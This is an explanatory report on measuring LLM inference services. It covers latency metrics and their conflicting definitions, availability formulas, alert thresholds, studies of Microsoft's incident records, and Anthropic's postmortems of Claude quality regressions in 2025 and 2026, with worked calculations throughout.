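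The function f converts waiting time into a penalty, and α sets the penalty's weight. In the open-loop test on vLLM, smooth goodput rose with the request rate while the server had spare capacity, then fell once requests were queuing, whereas throughput levelled off.

Smooth goodput depends on choices the operator must make. At the reading speed Agrawal and colleagues use, ten tokens last 1.7 seconds, which covers the one-second pause. At Wang and colleagues' default of 20 tokens per second, they last half a second, so the reader has to wait. The benefit also rises with the number of tokens, so a long-winded answer scores higher than a concise one. The experiments didn't measure reader satisfaction, so they don't show that smooth goodput predicts it any better than the older limits.

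Agrawal and colleagues later agreed with part of this criticism. They also found that TPOT can conceal long pauses, and they recommend the fluidity index, which likewise uses deadlines. The documentation of etalon, a tool that measures the index, defines it as the share of an answer's tokens that arrive on time. A token that arrives early leaves extra time for the next ones, so holding back finished tokens doesn't raise the index. After a missed deadline, the extra time resets to zero and the count starts again. Under that definition, a ten-second pause in a 301-token answer can count as one late token, giving an index of 99.7%. Measuring the longest pause in each answer, a simpler metric in Gaikwad's vocabulary, would reveal the delay.

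Agrawal and colleagues tested these measures on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Accepted drafts arrive in a burst, and rejected ones cause a delay. About 75% of the gaps between tokens were close to zero. The median TPOT was lower by a factor of 1.3, but it didn't reflect the increases in TTFT and in p99 TPOT, which was 1.16 times as high as without the technique.

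Researchers still disagree about combining the two delays into one number. Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, propose dividing end-to-end time by the number of output tokens. They argue that TPOT often stays flat on a busy server while the queue grows, so a measure that includes the queue gives earlier warning. Agrawal and colleagues had already criticised this kind of measure. In their example, two customers each wait 10 seconds in the queue, and their answers then arrive at 20 ms per token. The result is 1.02 seconds per token for a 10-token answer but 0.03 seconds for a 1,000-token answer, although both customers had the same unacceptable wait. Reporting TTFT and TPOT separately, as Gaikwad advises, avoids this problem.

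The incentive to drop late requests is easier to reduce. The *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests commercial models, counts a timeout or server error as an output speed of zero, so a dropped request scores worse than a slow one.

### One run, several results

Two latency figures are comparable only if the tools that produced them used the same formula. NVIDIA's *Metrics* treats "inter-token latency" as another name for TPOT and leaves TTFT out of the average. According to AWS, Inference Perf does the same, but LLMPerf includes TTFT. *InferenceBench* (2026) uses "inter-token latency" for the time between streamed chunks, which may contain several tokens. The table applies these definitions to the 301-token answer described earlier, assuming the 300 tokens after the first arrive in chunks of five.

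| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TPOT without TTFT | 6.0 s ÷ 300 | 20 ms |
| Average including TTFT | 6.4 s ÷ 301 | 21.3 ms |
| Average gap between chunks | 6.0 s ÷ 60 | 100 ms |
| Output speed without TTFT | 300 ÷ 6.0 s | 50 tokens per second |
| Output speed including TTFT | 301 ÷ 6.4 s | 47 tokens per second |

Including TTFT makes little difference here because the answer is long. For an 11-token answer with the same TTFT and pace, it would raise the average from 20 to almost 55 ms. Definitions can also change within one publication. Artificial Analysis redefined output speed to include TTFT on 3 November 2026, so its speeds before and after that date are not directly comparable.

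Modular points out that an average over many requests also depends on whether answers or gaps are weighted equally. Suppose one answer has 10 gaps of 100 ms and another has 1,000 gaps of 20 ms. The average is 60 ms if each answer counts equally and about 21 ms if each gap does.

The program that measures latency can add delay of its own. Chandrasekar and Kramberger, who work at Google, tested several tools on a simulated server that added almost none. At a target of 1,000 requests per second, tools that run as a single process added between 8 ms and 58 seconds, because tokens that had already arrived were waiting for the tool to record them. Inference Perf, which spreads the work over many processes, added 0.63 ms. The paper promotes Inference Perf, and the extreme load suits its argument, but the use of a simulated server shows that the delay came from the tools.

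Their explanation uses a standard result about queues:

average wait = λ × E[S²] ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here λ is the rate at which tokens arrive, E[S²] is the average of the squared handling time, and ρ is the share of time the program is busy. As ρ approaches 1, the wait grows without limit. With the same handling times, tokens wait nine times as long when the program is busy 90% of the time as when it is busy half the time. A company that measured its server with an overloaded tool could buy more processors and see no improvement.

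### Fast errors and slow reasoning

Many current models reason before they answer, and the provider may hide that text from the customer. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) reports TTFT for OpenAI's GPT-5, now an old model, at four levels of reasoning effort. In one set of questions, the median rose from 0.9 seconds at the minimal level to 22.3 seconds at the high level. An increase that large could come from an overloaded server or from customers choosing more reasoning. Recording queue time and reasoning tokens separately would help an operator distinguish the two.

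If the provider streams the reasoning, TTFT measures only the time to the first reasoning token, which may arrive long before any part of the answer. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports the time to the first answer token, which includes the reasoning time. *When to Think, When to Speak* (2026) proposes measures for models that alternate between hidden reasoning and visible text, such as the average number of hidden tokens between visible passages. These counts don't depend on server speed, so they can only approximate how long a person waits.

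Goodput, like a server's count of successful requests, includes wrong answers that arrive on time. A company can reduce latency by having a model reason less, which may make its answers worse. Anthropic once traded quality for speed in Claude Code. Gaikwad's draft defines a stricter measure, agentic goodput, as the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and within the targets. Computing it requires more than server timings.

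## Error rates and automatic alerts: Microsoft's incident records

When a request fails outright, the server usually returns an error code. Companies use these codes to calculate success rates and trigger automatic alerts. Public status pages rarely show how well the alerts work, because they don't list false alarms or explain how staff learned of a fault. Two studies of Microsoft's internal incident records give some of this information.

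### Which codes count as failures

HTTP is the protocol that apps and browsers use to exchange messages with servers, and its status codes have standard meanings. The definition of 429 below comes from *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012), and the others come from the HTTP standard published by the RFC Editor. The last column follows Microsoft's monitoring reference for Azure OpenAI, its service for businesses that use OpenAI's models.

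| Code | Standard meaning | Lowers Azure OpenAI's availability rate |
|---|---|---|
| 408 | The complete request did not arrive in the time the server was prepared to wait | No |
| 429 | The user sent too many requests in a given time | No |
| 500 | The server met an unexpected condition | Yes |
| 503 | The server is temporarily overloaded or under maintenance | Yes |
| 504 | A gateway got no timely response from the server behind it | Yes |

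Microsoft's formula is:

availability = (total calls − responses with a code of 500 or higher) ÷ total calls

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests. It answers 9,700 and returns 120 responses with code 408, 130 with 429, 30 with 500 and 20 with 503. Only 97% of the requests got an answer, but availability is 99.5% because it counts just the 500 and 503 responses as errors. An older Microsoft metric, "Total Errors", would count all 300, but Microsoft tells customers not to use it for Azure OpenAI. They can still break down their requests by status code and add up the errors themselves.

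Leaving out the 400s is reasonable when the customer made the mistake, such as by sending a malformed request, but less clearly so for 429. Azure customers who reserve a fixed amount of capacity receive this code once they have used all of it, which may mean that they bought too little. But the operator's own software can also be at fault. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a bug in a gateway that passes requests to several model providers. After certain provider errors, the gateway failed to reduce a counter that it used for rate limits, so the limit stayed in force permanently and could lock customers out however few requests they sent. Under Microsoft's formula, a service that returned only these 429s would have 100% availability.

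### An alert at 4% over 60 minutes

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the record of an incident that one of Microsoft's automatic monitors opened. The monitor counts a service's calls to other services and how many fail. If more than 4% failed in the past 60 minutes, it marks the service as unhealthy and opens a high-severity incident. It also attaches a list of the errors and a link to a troubleshooting guide. In the published incident, the list covers 82 failures. Expired secret keys appear in six of them, which allowed engineers to find the cause quickly.

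The threshold's effect depends on traffic. At 20 requests an hour, one failure is 5% and triggers the alert, but at a million requests an hour, 40,000 failures are exactly 4% and do not trigger it.

Suppose both services have a success objective of 99.9%. If the small service fails one request in a thousand, it meets the objective but still has about 14 failures in 30 days, and nearly every one raises an alert. The large service could fail 39,000 requests an hour all month, 39 times what its objective permits, without raising any alert.

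The threshold and the window also determine how quickly the alert arrives. If traffic is steady and nothing was failing before, the wait is:

time to alert = 4% ÷ failure rate × 60 minutes

A complete outage triggers the alert after 2.4 minutes. If 10% of requests fail, it takes 24 minutes, and if 5% fail, it takes 48. A complete outage that lasts only two minutes never triggers it, because the failure rate over the hour reaches 3.3%. After a ten-minute outage, the hourly failure rate stays above 4% for almost another hour, so engineers who look only at the alert can't tell that the service has recovered.

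### The trade between missed faults and false alarms

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of the company's handbook, lists four properties for evaluating alerts: precision, recall, how long they take to detect a problem, and how long they keep firing after it is resolved. Precision and recall are measured against significant events, the cases an alert should catch. Raising the alert threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall.

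The table shows this calculation for an imaginary service that receives 100 requests an hour. For 715 hours of the month, each request has a 1% chance of failing, which the company considers normal. A fault raises the chance to 5% in the other five hours. The monitor checks at the end of every hour, and failures are independent.

| Alert when failures exceed | Expected false alarms | Faulty hours detected, out of 5 | Precision |
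|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57 | 4.4 | 7% |
| 4% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 53% |
| 6% | 0.05 | 1.2 | 96% |

With the alert threshold at 2%, the monitor catches nearly every faulty hour, but engineers investigate about 14 alerts for each one they find. Raising the threshold to 6% makes almost every alert real, but the monitor then misses most of the faulty hours. The right choice depends on how harmful a missed fault is compared with an unnecessary investigation.

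The service is the same in all three rows, but the expected number of alerts falls from about 61 to 5 and then to 1. A company that reported a drop from 61 alerts to 5 could have improved its service or only raised the threshold. Alert counts are comparable over time only if the rules, the traffic and the set of monitors stay the same, or if the company publishes any changes to them.

False alarms can also cause missed faults. *AlertGuardian* (2026), a paper on large cloud systems, attributes many unnecessary alerts to hand-written rules with thresholds so low that normal fluctuations crossed them. Engineers who receive too many of these alerts may overlook the important ones, so nobody acts on a fault that the monitor detected.

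Google recommends basing alert thresholds on the error budget. The burn rate measures how fast a service uses that budget, and at a rate of 1 the budget runs out exactly at the end of the period. With a 99.9% objective, a 4% failure rate is a burn rate of 40, which exhausts a 30-day budget in 18 hours. Google suggests calling an engineer when the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over both the past hour and the past five minutes. That is a failure rate of 1.44%, so the service with a million requests an hour would trigger an alert at about 14,400 failures instead of 40,000. Because the five-minute rate must also exceed the limit, the alert stops about five minutes after the errors do. Additional rules with longer windows detect slower use of the budget.

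Google advises against alerting only after the error rate has stayed high for some time. If an alert requires ten minutes of continuous errors, a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten will never trigger it.

None of these rules works well for the service with 20 requests an hour. Google suggests adding artificial requests, among other measures, so that one chance failure has less effect on the error rate. But artificial requests can hide a real fault. If the company adds 80 test requests an hour and all of them succeed, four of the 20 customer requests can fail and the overall error rate is still only 4%. Combining several small services into one measurement creates a similar problem, because one service can fail completely without changing the combined rate much.

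### Faults that people found first

Chen and colleagues compared incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services, including Azure OpenAI, with an equal number from its other cloud services. The records run from June 2020 to February 2024, an early period for these services. The researchers found hundreds of thousands of generative-AI incidents by searching for service names and for words such as "GPT" in incident titles.

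| | Generative AI | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors detected | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitor-detected incidents | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among human-detected incidents | 6.6% | 4.8% |

Monitors for generative AI therefore did worse on both measures. People found a larger share of the incidents first, and a larger share of the alerts were false. A difference in thresholds alone would normally improve one figure and worsen the other. Excluding false alarms hardly changes the comparison, since people still found about 39% of the real incidents first in generative AI and 14% in the other services.

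Chen and colleagues describe the human-detected incidents as missed alarms, but this is only an approximation. A customer may report a fault a few minutes before a monitor would have caught it, so counting every such incident as a missed alarm overstates how often the monitors failed. The database also has no record of faults that nobody noticed, which makes the monitors look better than they were.

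The researchers offer several explanations. Of the generative-AI services, 45.9% were still in development or preview. Many monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of cloud service and did not suit these ones well. Users were often the first to notice invalid answers. The monitoring was also less varied, with 25.9 different monitors for every 100 monitor-detected incidents, compared with 74.4 in other services. A few oversensitive monitors raising repeated alerts could produce the same ratio, so it doesn't prove that there were too few monitors.

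To study symptoms, Chen and colleagues selected high-severity incidents with a detailed account of the cause and excluded false alarms. Slow or failing services accounted for 49.8% of these incidents and failed deployments for 35.7%. In the remaining 14.5%, the service returned invalid output without reporting an error. These cases included poor or meaningless answers (10.7% of the incidents studied), some of which can come from faulty processors, and content filter malfunctions (3.8%), which let harmful material through or blocked legitimate requests and answers.

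A monitor that counts error codes would miss these incidents unless they also caused errors elsewhere. The 14.5% is a share of serious incidents that someone noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how many answers were bad. Chen and colleagues considered three ways to detect invalid output automatically: asking the model to judge its own answer, training another model on human-labelled examples, and checking whether repeated attempts agree. They judged all three too expensive or not fully effective at the time.

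Late or unclear detection can also delay repairs. Monitor-detected incidents went to the right team first time in 90.7% of cases, partly because the alert identifies the failing service. Staff had to reassign 14.3% of human-detected generative AI incidents. Engineers also resolved monitor-detected incidents faster. This doesn't prove that better monitors would shorten every repair, because the faults that monitors can detect may also be easier to fix.

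### Serious incidents from April to June 2025

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers a Microsoft platform that runs language, vision and speech models. Microsoft rates incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4. The researchers examined all 156 incidents at level 2 or 2.5 over three months. Level 2.5 is for incidents that had the same impact as level 2 and were resolved by staff during business hours.

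| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine, the software that runs the model | 94 | 60% |
| Infrastructure, such as faulty machines | 31 | 20% |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% |
| Operations, such as rollouts and badly set alerts | 6 | 4% |

Timeouts made up about 40% of the engine failures, and resource exhaustion made up another 29%. Most of the configuration failures involved missing or incorrect headers, which are the labels that accompany a request.

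Ranganathan and colleagues assigned an error code to each of the 156 serious incidents. Code 500 accounts for 115 incidents, 408 for 16, 503 for 14, 429 and 424 for five each, and 504 for one. Code 424 means that a request failed because another request it depended on had failed. In total, 26 incidents, or 17%, have codes in the 400s, which Azure OpenAI's availability formula would not count as failures.

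No incident in the list has a success code. In one case the researchers describe, the platform produced malformed speech output that caused errors in the software that had to read it. An invalid answer that caused no such error could easily be missing from this sample.

Automatic systems detected 115 incidents, or 74%, before a customer reported them. There were also 115 incidents with code 500, but these are not necessarily the same incidents. About 96% of all incidents affected a single endpoint, an address to which customers send requests. An average for the whole platform can hide such a fault. If 50 endpoints have equal traffic and one fails completely, the overall failure rate is 2%, too low to trigger an alert set at 4%. Monitoring each endpoint separately solves this, but endpoints with little traffic may then have too few requests to monitor reliably. The researchers found that low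 traffic had delayed detection in one incident, and they recommend thresholds that adapt to traffic levels.

In 75 incidents, or 48%, engineers took no action beyond monitoring, typically because the fault was brief or the system recovered by itself. These were not necessarily false alarms. Among the cases Chen and colleagues studied closely, 19.7% also resolved themselves, and none of those were false alarms. A failed request affected the customer even if nobody had to repair anything, and someone at Microsoft still had to look at each incident and decide not to intervene.

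Engineers resolved 44 incidents (28%) with an urgent change to code or configuration, 15 by adding capacity, 14 by restarting machines, seven by redirecting traffic and one by deleting deployments. The 75th percentile of time from an incident's start to its resolution was about 32 hours in April and 49 hours in May.

### Timeouts that the servers recorded as successes

Ranganathan and colleagues describe one fault in which customers received errors for tasks that the servers completed successfully. Customers sent long tasks to a front end, which passed them to the servers behind it. The front end reached its time limit while a server was still working and returned code 408, a timeout error, to the customer. The server later finished the task and returned code 200, which means success.

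If Microsoft calculated the success rate from the servers' logs, these requests would all count as successes. The Azure OpenAI formula would still miss the failures if Microsoft measured at the front end, because the front end returned 408 and the formula counts only codes of 500 or above. In the HTTP standard, 408 means that a request arrived too slowly, whereas 504 means that a gateway waited too long for another server. If the front end had returned 504 for the same events, the formula would have counted them as failures and the availability rate would have been lower.

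The study's own success rate divides successful requests by valid requests and excludes "client-side issues". The researchers report that this rate rose as the number of 408s fell, so they must have counted at least some 408s as failures, which the Azure formula does not do.

Engineers addressed the timeouts by keeping connections active during long tasks, for example by streaming the answer in pieces. For one affected customer, the share of requests that ended in a 408 timeout fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. The researchers checked that no other repair or capacity expansion overlapped with the change, and they saw similar improvements for other customers. They call the association "directional". The published figures cover one customer in two months, both before the main study period, with no comparison group, and a change in the length of that customer's tasks could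 also have contributed.

A problem of this kind would not have appeared in the latency figures for April to June. The table gives percentiles, in seconds, for time to first token (TTFT) and time to last token.

| Measure | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTFT, p50 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| TTFT, p75 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Time to last token, p50 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Time to last token, p75 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

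Three quarters of the requests finished in less than a second, but timeouts were the most common engine failure. At a timeout rate of 2.72%, the affected requests would all lie above the 97th percentile, far beyond the 75th. Ranganathan and colleagues chose the 50th and 75th percentiles because they consider them more useful for daily work than extreme values. These percentiles still showed a gradual slowdown, which the researchers think may reflect growing load. The platform generated 27% more tokens in June than in April.

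### Why 61.7% and 74% are not a trend

The earlier study and the 2025 study counted different things, so their figures of 61.7% and 74% don't show that Microsoft's monitors got better at detecting generative-AI incidents.

| | Chen and colleagues | Ranganathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2020 to February 2024 | April to June 2025 |
| Services | Many, nearly half in development or preview | One platform in production |
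| Incidents | Hundreds of thousands, at all levels of severity | 156, at levels 2 and 2.5 |
| Automatic detection means | A monitor, not a person, reported the incident | An alert came before any customer report |

Severity alone could account for the difference. A fault that makes half of all requests fail is more likely to cross an alert threshold than one that affects a few customers, so a sample of serious incidents should show more automatic detection even if the monitors are the same. The earlier sample also includes false alarms. Microsoft would have to apply one definition to the same services and severity levels in both periods to establish a trend.

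### Evidence from 2026

The 2026 studies closest to this subject don't repeat Microsoft's comparison between people and monitors. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examines user-reported failures of open-source models, so it can't show what share of faults a monitor would have found.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 providers in 2025 and 2026, mainly to study how they affected people who write automated trading software. The registry relies on public notices, so it can't include faults that providers never noticed or never announced. Its incident counts depend strongly on the counting rule. For 17 companies that develop AI models, Wu started with 5,291 status reports. Merging duplicates left 3,085 incidents, and only 709 of those were relevant to developers and lasted between one hour and a day.

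*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) provides more direct evidence of slow detection, listing public AI incidents with the time each took to detect. An overloaded vLLM server took half an hour to detect, and a change in GPT-4's behaviour in March 2023 took a week. One system that looked up answers in an outdated index of banking rules ran for 120 days before anyone detected the fault. These examples are different types of failure, so they don't give an average, but they show how long a fault can last when it causes no error.

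Pandey and Singh call such faults silent, in contrast to loud ones that produce error codes, crashes or failed health checks. They argue that the most severe failures in gateways are silent. Their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent. Both researchers work for a company called Metriqual, and they found some of the faults while testing a gateway. The general claim therefore needs more evidence, but one of their cases clearly shows how a service can lose information while every request succeeds.

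Pandey and Singh were running hundreds of test conversations at once through a gateway that stored each conversation's history. Sometimes two processes handled the same conversation at the same time. Each read the history, added a new exchange, called the model and saved the result, so whichever saved last overwrote the other's addition. The model then answered later messages without the lost exchange. Every request returned code 200, and latency and error rates stayed normal. Pandey and Singh discovered the fault only because they were also scoring how consistently the model kept to its assigned persona, and the scores dropped when many conversations ran at once.

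## Worse answers from a working service: Claude in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of periods when Claude's answers got worse while the service kept running. Uptime figures and error codes rarely show this kind of fault. In both periods, users noticed a problem before Anthropic's tests detected it.

### Three faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in time. They affected models that are now old, such as Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic ran these models on processors from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and sold access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so a fault could affect some customers but not others.

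The routing fault began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 1 million tokens. Some ordinary requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread load between servers unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's service the share peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix did not reach all of its own platforms and Google's until 16 September.

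On 25 August, a wrong setting on the Google processors began corrupting output. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear, so a user who wrote in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of an answer, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. This affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the setting.

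The third fault was in sampling, the step that chooses each token. The model gives every candidate token a probability, and the program discards the unlikely ones and picks one of the rest at random. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and it sometimes dropped the most likely one. For example, if the model gives "Paris" a 97% probability after "The capital of France is" and the program drops "Paris", it has to choose from the tokens that share the remaining 3%.

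A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this error. Engineers removed it on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The error then appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, and it could change when engineers switched on debugging tools. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the error on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change on Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports consistent with the error. Engineers never reproduced the error on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too.

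### Shares of requests and shares of users

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page, says the routing fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Faults in a small percentage of requests can affect a large share of users, because each user sends many requests. If faults were independent, the calculation for slow calls in an agent's session would apply here too. At a fault rate of 0.8%, a user who sends 50 requests would have a 33% chance of encountering at least one fault (1 − 0.992⁵⁰), and one who sends 200 would have an 80% chance.

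Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once the wrong server had handled a request, the same server was likely to handle the follow-ups. This meant that requests were not independent. The table shows the effect for 1,000 imaginary users who send 50 requests each. In every row, an average of 400 of their 50,000 requests go to the wrong server.

| How long a user stays on one server | Users affected | Misrouted requests per affected user |
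|---|---|---|
| One request | 331 | 1.2 |
| Ten requests | 39 | 10 |
| All 50 requests | 8 | 50 |

Both rows have a request rate of 0.8%. In the top row, a third of users get an odd answer or two and may dismiss it. In the bottom row, eight people find the assistant consistently worse, while nearly everyone else has a normal day. Stickiness also helps explain why some users in 2025 complained of a sharp decline while others saw no change.

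The calculated 33% is close to Anthropic's 30% only by coincidence. Anthropic's figure covers Claude Code users, including those who were active when the fault was at its worst, whereas the 0.8% and 16% are shares of all Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic did not publish a count of users with more than, say, ten misrouted messages, which would show how many people had seriously degraded service.

### How an average hides a fault

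Suppose users normally give a thumbs-down to 2% of the answers they rate, and a fault raises this to 6% for the answers it affects. If s is the affected share of rated answers, the overall rate is:

overall rate = (1 − s) × 2% + s × 6%

When the fault triples the complaint rate for the answers it affects, the overall complaint rate rises from 2% to 2.03% if 0.8% of answers are affected, and to 2.64% if 16% are. The unaffected answers dilute the increase.

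To detect such a shift, a company needs enough ratings from before and after it. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none (5% significance). The number of rated answers needed in each group is then roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two thumbs-down rates. Detecting the rise to 2.64% takes about 9,000 rated answers per group, and detecting the rise to 2.03% takes about 3 million. The formula squares the difference between the rates, so a shift one-twentieth the size needs about 350 times as many ratings.

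Even 3 million ratings may not be enough, because ratings also change when new customers arrive or a feature changes. Users can also give high ratings for flattery as well as accuracy. If the thumbs-down rate normally varies by 0.1 percentage points from week to week, a rise of 0.03 points will not stand out however many ratings the company collects. In early August, Anthropic could not distinguish the first complaints from normal variation in feedback.

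Separating the answers by server makes the fault much easier to find. The company would then compare 6% with 2%, which takes only about 370 ratings per group. With 0.8% of answers affected, it would have 370 ratings from the faulty servers after collecting a total of about 46,000.

But the engineers have to think of making that comparison. They could also divide the ratings by factors such as model, region, app version and time of day. At a 5% significance level, about one comparison in twenty will show a difference by chance. Anthropic saw negative reports jump on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but did not immediately connect the two because the change seemed routine.

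### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is an agent that reads and edits a programmer's files. The program around the model, often called the harness, supplies the model's instructions, settings and record of the conversation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints of spring 2026 to three changes in the harness. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and a toolkit for building agents, but not the API, so a monitor that sent test requests through the API would not have detected the problem.

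The earliest change was a deliberate one to Claude Code's effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the application appeared frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, which in its tests had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits for most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

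Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, had defended medium effort as "a sweet spot" between intelligence, speed and cost for most users. He pointed out that a dialog had announced the change and let people opt out. One programmer replied that he had not known about the change until the quality of the output collapsed, and that he lost perhaps a day of work. So although most users kept the default, that is poor evidence that they preferred it.

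On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. The new code was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn of that session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the code also deleted the reasoning behind the current step. Claude went on working but became forgetful and repetitive, and it chose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

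The last of the three changes was an instruction about length. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so engineers told it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more. In several weeks of internal testing, the instruction didn't lower any score in the chosen set of evaluations, and Anthropic released it on 16 April. While investigating users' complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

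### Indirect traces

The bug that deleted reasoning also showed up in the service's own counts as cache misses. At each turn, a model needs the whole conversation so far. Prompt caching lets it reuse the work already done on the earlier part, as long as that part stays the same. Deleting old reasoning changed the earlier part, so later requests missed the cache. If a session holds 100,000 tokens and each turn adds 1,000, a request that hits the cache must process about 1,000 tokens, while one that misses may have to process up to 100,000. Anthropic believes this is why users reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected.

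A cache-miss rate has an advantage over ratings because the server can record a hit or a miss for every request. Suppose 95% of requests normally hit the cache, and a bug reduces this to 20% in one session out of twenty. If all sessions are equally long, the overall hit rate falls to about 91%, and a busy service could detect that change quickly. The measure would work best without the first request after a long break, which misses the cache even without a bug.

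Such a trace does not show what caused it. OpenAI investigated similar reports that Codex was using up customers' limits too quickly. It linked some of the reports to fraud-prevention systems that had wrongly restricted accounts, and it found no wider problem with Codex.

An agent's actions can be another indirect sign of worse answers. Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chip maker AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. According to Claw Times, which relays a report in The Register, the average number of times Claude read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. An automatic check for behaviour such as stopping too early or asking for needless permission recorded no violations before 8 March, then an average of ten a day until the end of the month.

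These counts come from one group's work and can't separate the effects of several changes. The timing fits the lower effort setting better than the deletion bug, which arrived later. Laurenzo also found that the depth of Claude's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, before either change. Cherny replied that Claude Code had begun hiding the reasoning from users, so the saved transcripts no longer contained it. He also mentioned a new mode, introduced on 9 February, in which the model decides how long to reason. Reads before an edit can be counted without seeing the reasoning, so that count is stronger evidence that Claude was working differently.

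### How the faults came to light

| Fault or change | In place | What led Anthropic to it |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | An investigation prompted by user reports |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | The same investigation |
| Lost tokens in sampling | 25 or 26 August to 12 September 2025 | Engineers saw it on Haiku 3.5, and user reports pointed to Opus 3 |
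| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Users objected to a deliberate change |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | User reports, then over a week to find and confirm the cause |
| Length limit | 16 to 20 April 2026 | A broader evaluation during the investigation |

The length limit is the only item whose detection Anthropic attributes to an evaluation, and it was in place for the shortest time. People were also the first to detect 38% of the generative-AI incidents in Microsoft's older records.

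Evaluations missed the 2025 faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a line with a syntax error may see the program fail and correct the line, so it still passes the test. Test scores, like ratings, also change little when a fault affects few requests. Suppose Claude normally passes 50% of a set of tasks, but only 30% when requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of tasks go there, the overall pass rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, and detecting the difference takes about 1.5 million tasks per group. If 16% go there, the pass rate falls by 3.2 points, and about 3,800 tasks per group are enough.

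Anthropic's engineers also checked answers by hand and released changes to small groups first. At a fault rate of 0.8%, someone who checks 20 independent answers has only a 15% chance of seeing a bad one. With sticky routing the chance is lower, since all 20 may come from the same healthy server.

In 2026 the tests had different gaps. The deletion bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that ran without a break would never trigger it. The code passed automated tests and several human and automated reviews. Staff used Claude Code every day, but many used a version for testing new features rather than the public one. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the application displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested public versions.

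Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis in 2025. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, particularly ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not simply read the bad answers and look for a pattern. Such limits protect customers but make a company depend more on the people who choose to report a problem. Some technical details, such as which server produced an answer, can help engineers sort complaints without reading the conversations.

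### Testing quality on the live service

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and it added a test for unexpected characters. It also promised tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy. The most important promise was to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, because a test on separate machines can't detect that customers' requests are going to the wrong server.

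These tests work best when engineers run them on each group of servers separately. If the pass rate is 50% on healthy servers and 30% on the wrong ones, about 90 tasks on each are enough to detect the difference, compared with 1.5 million when results from all servers are averaged together. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that few organisations can reliably assess output quality in production beyond error rates and latency.

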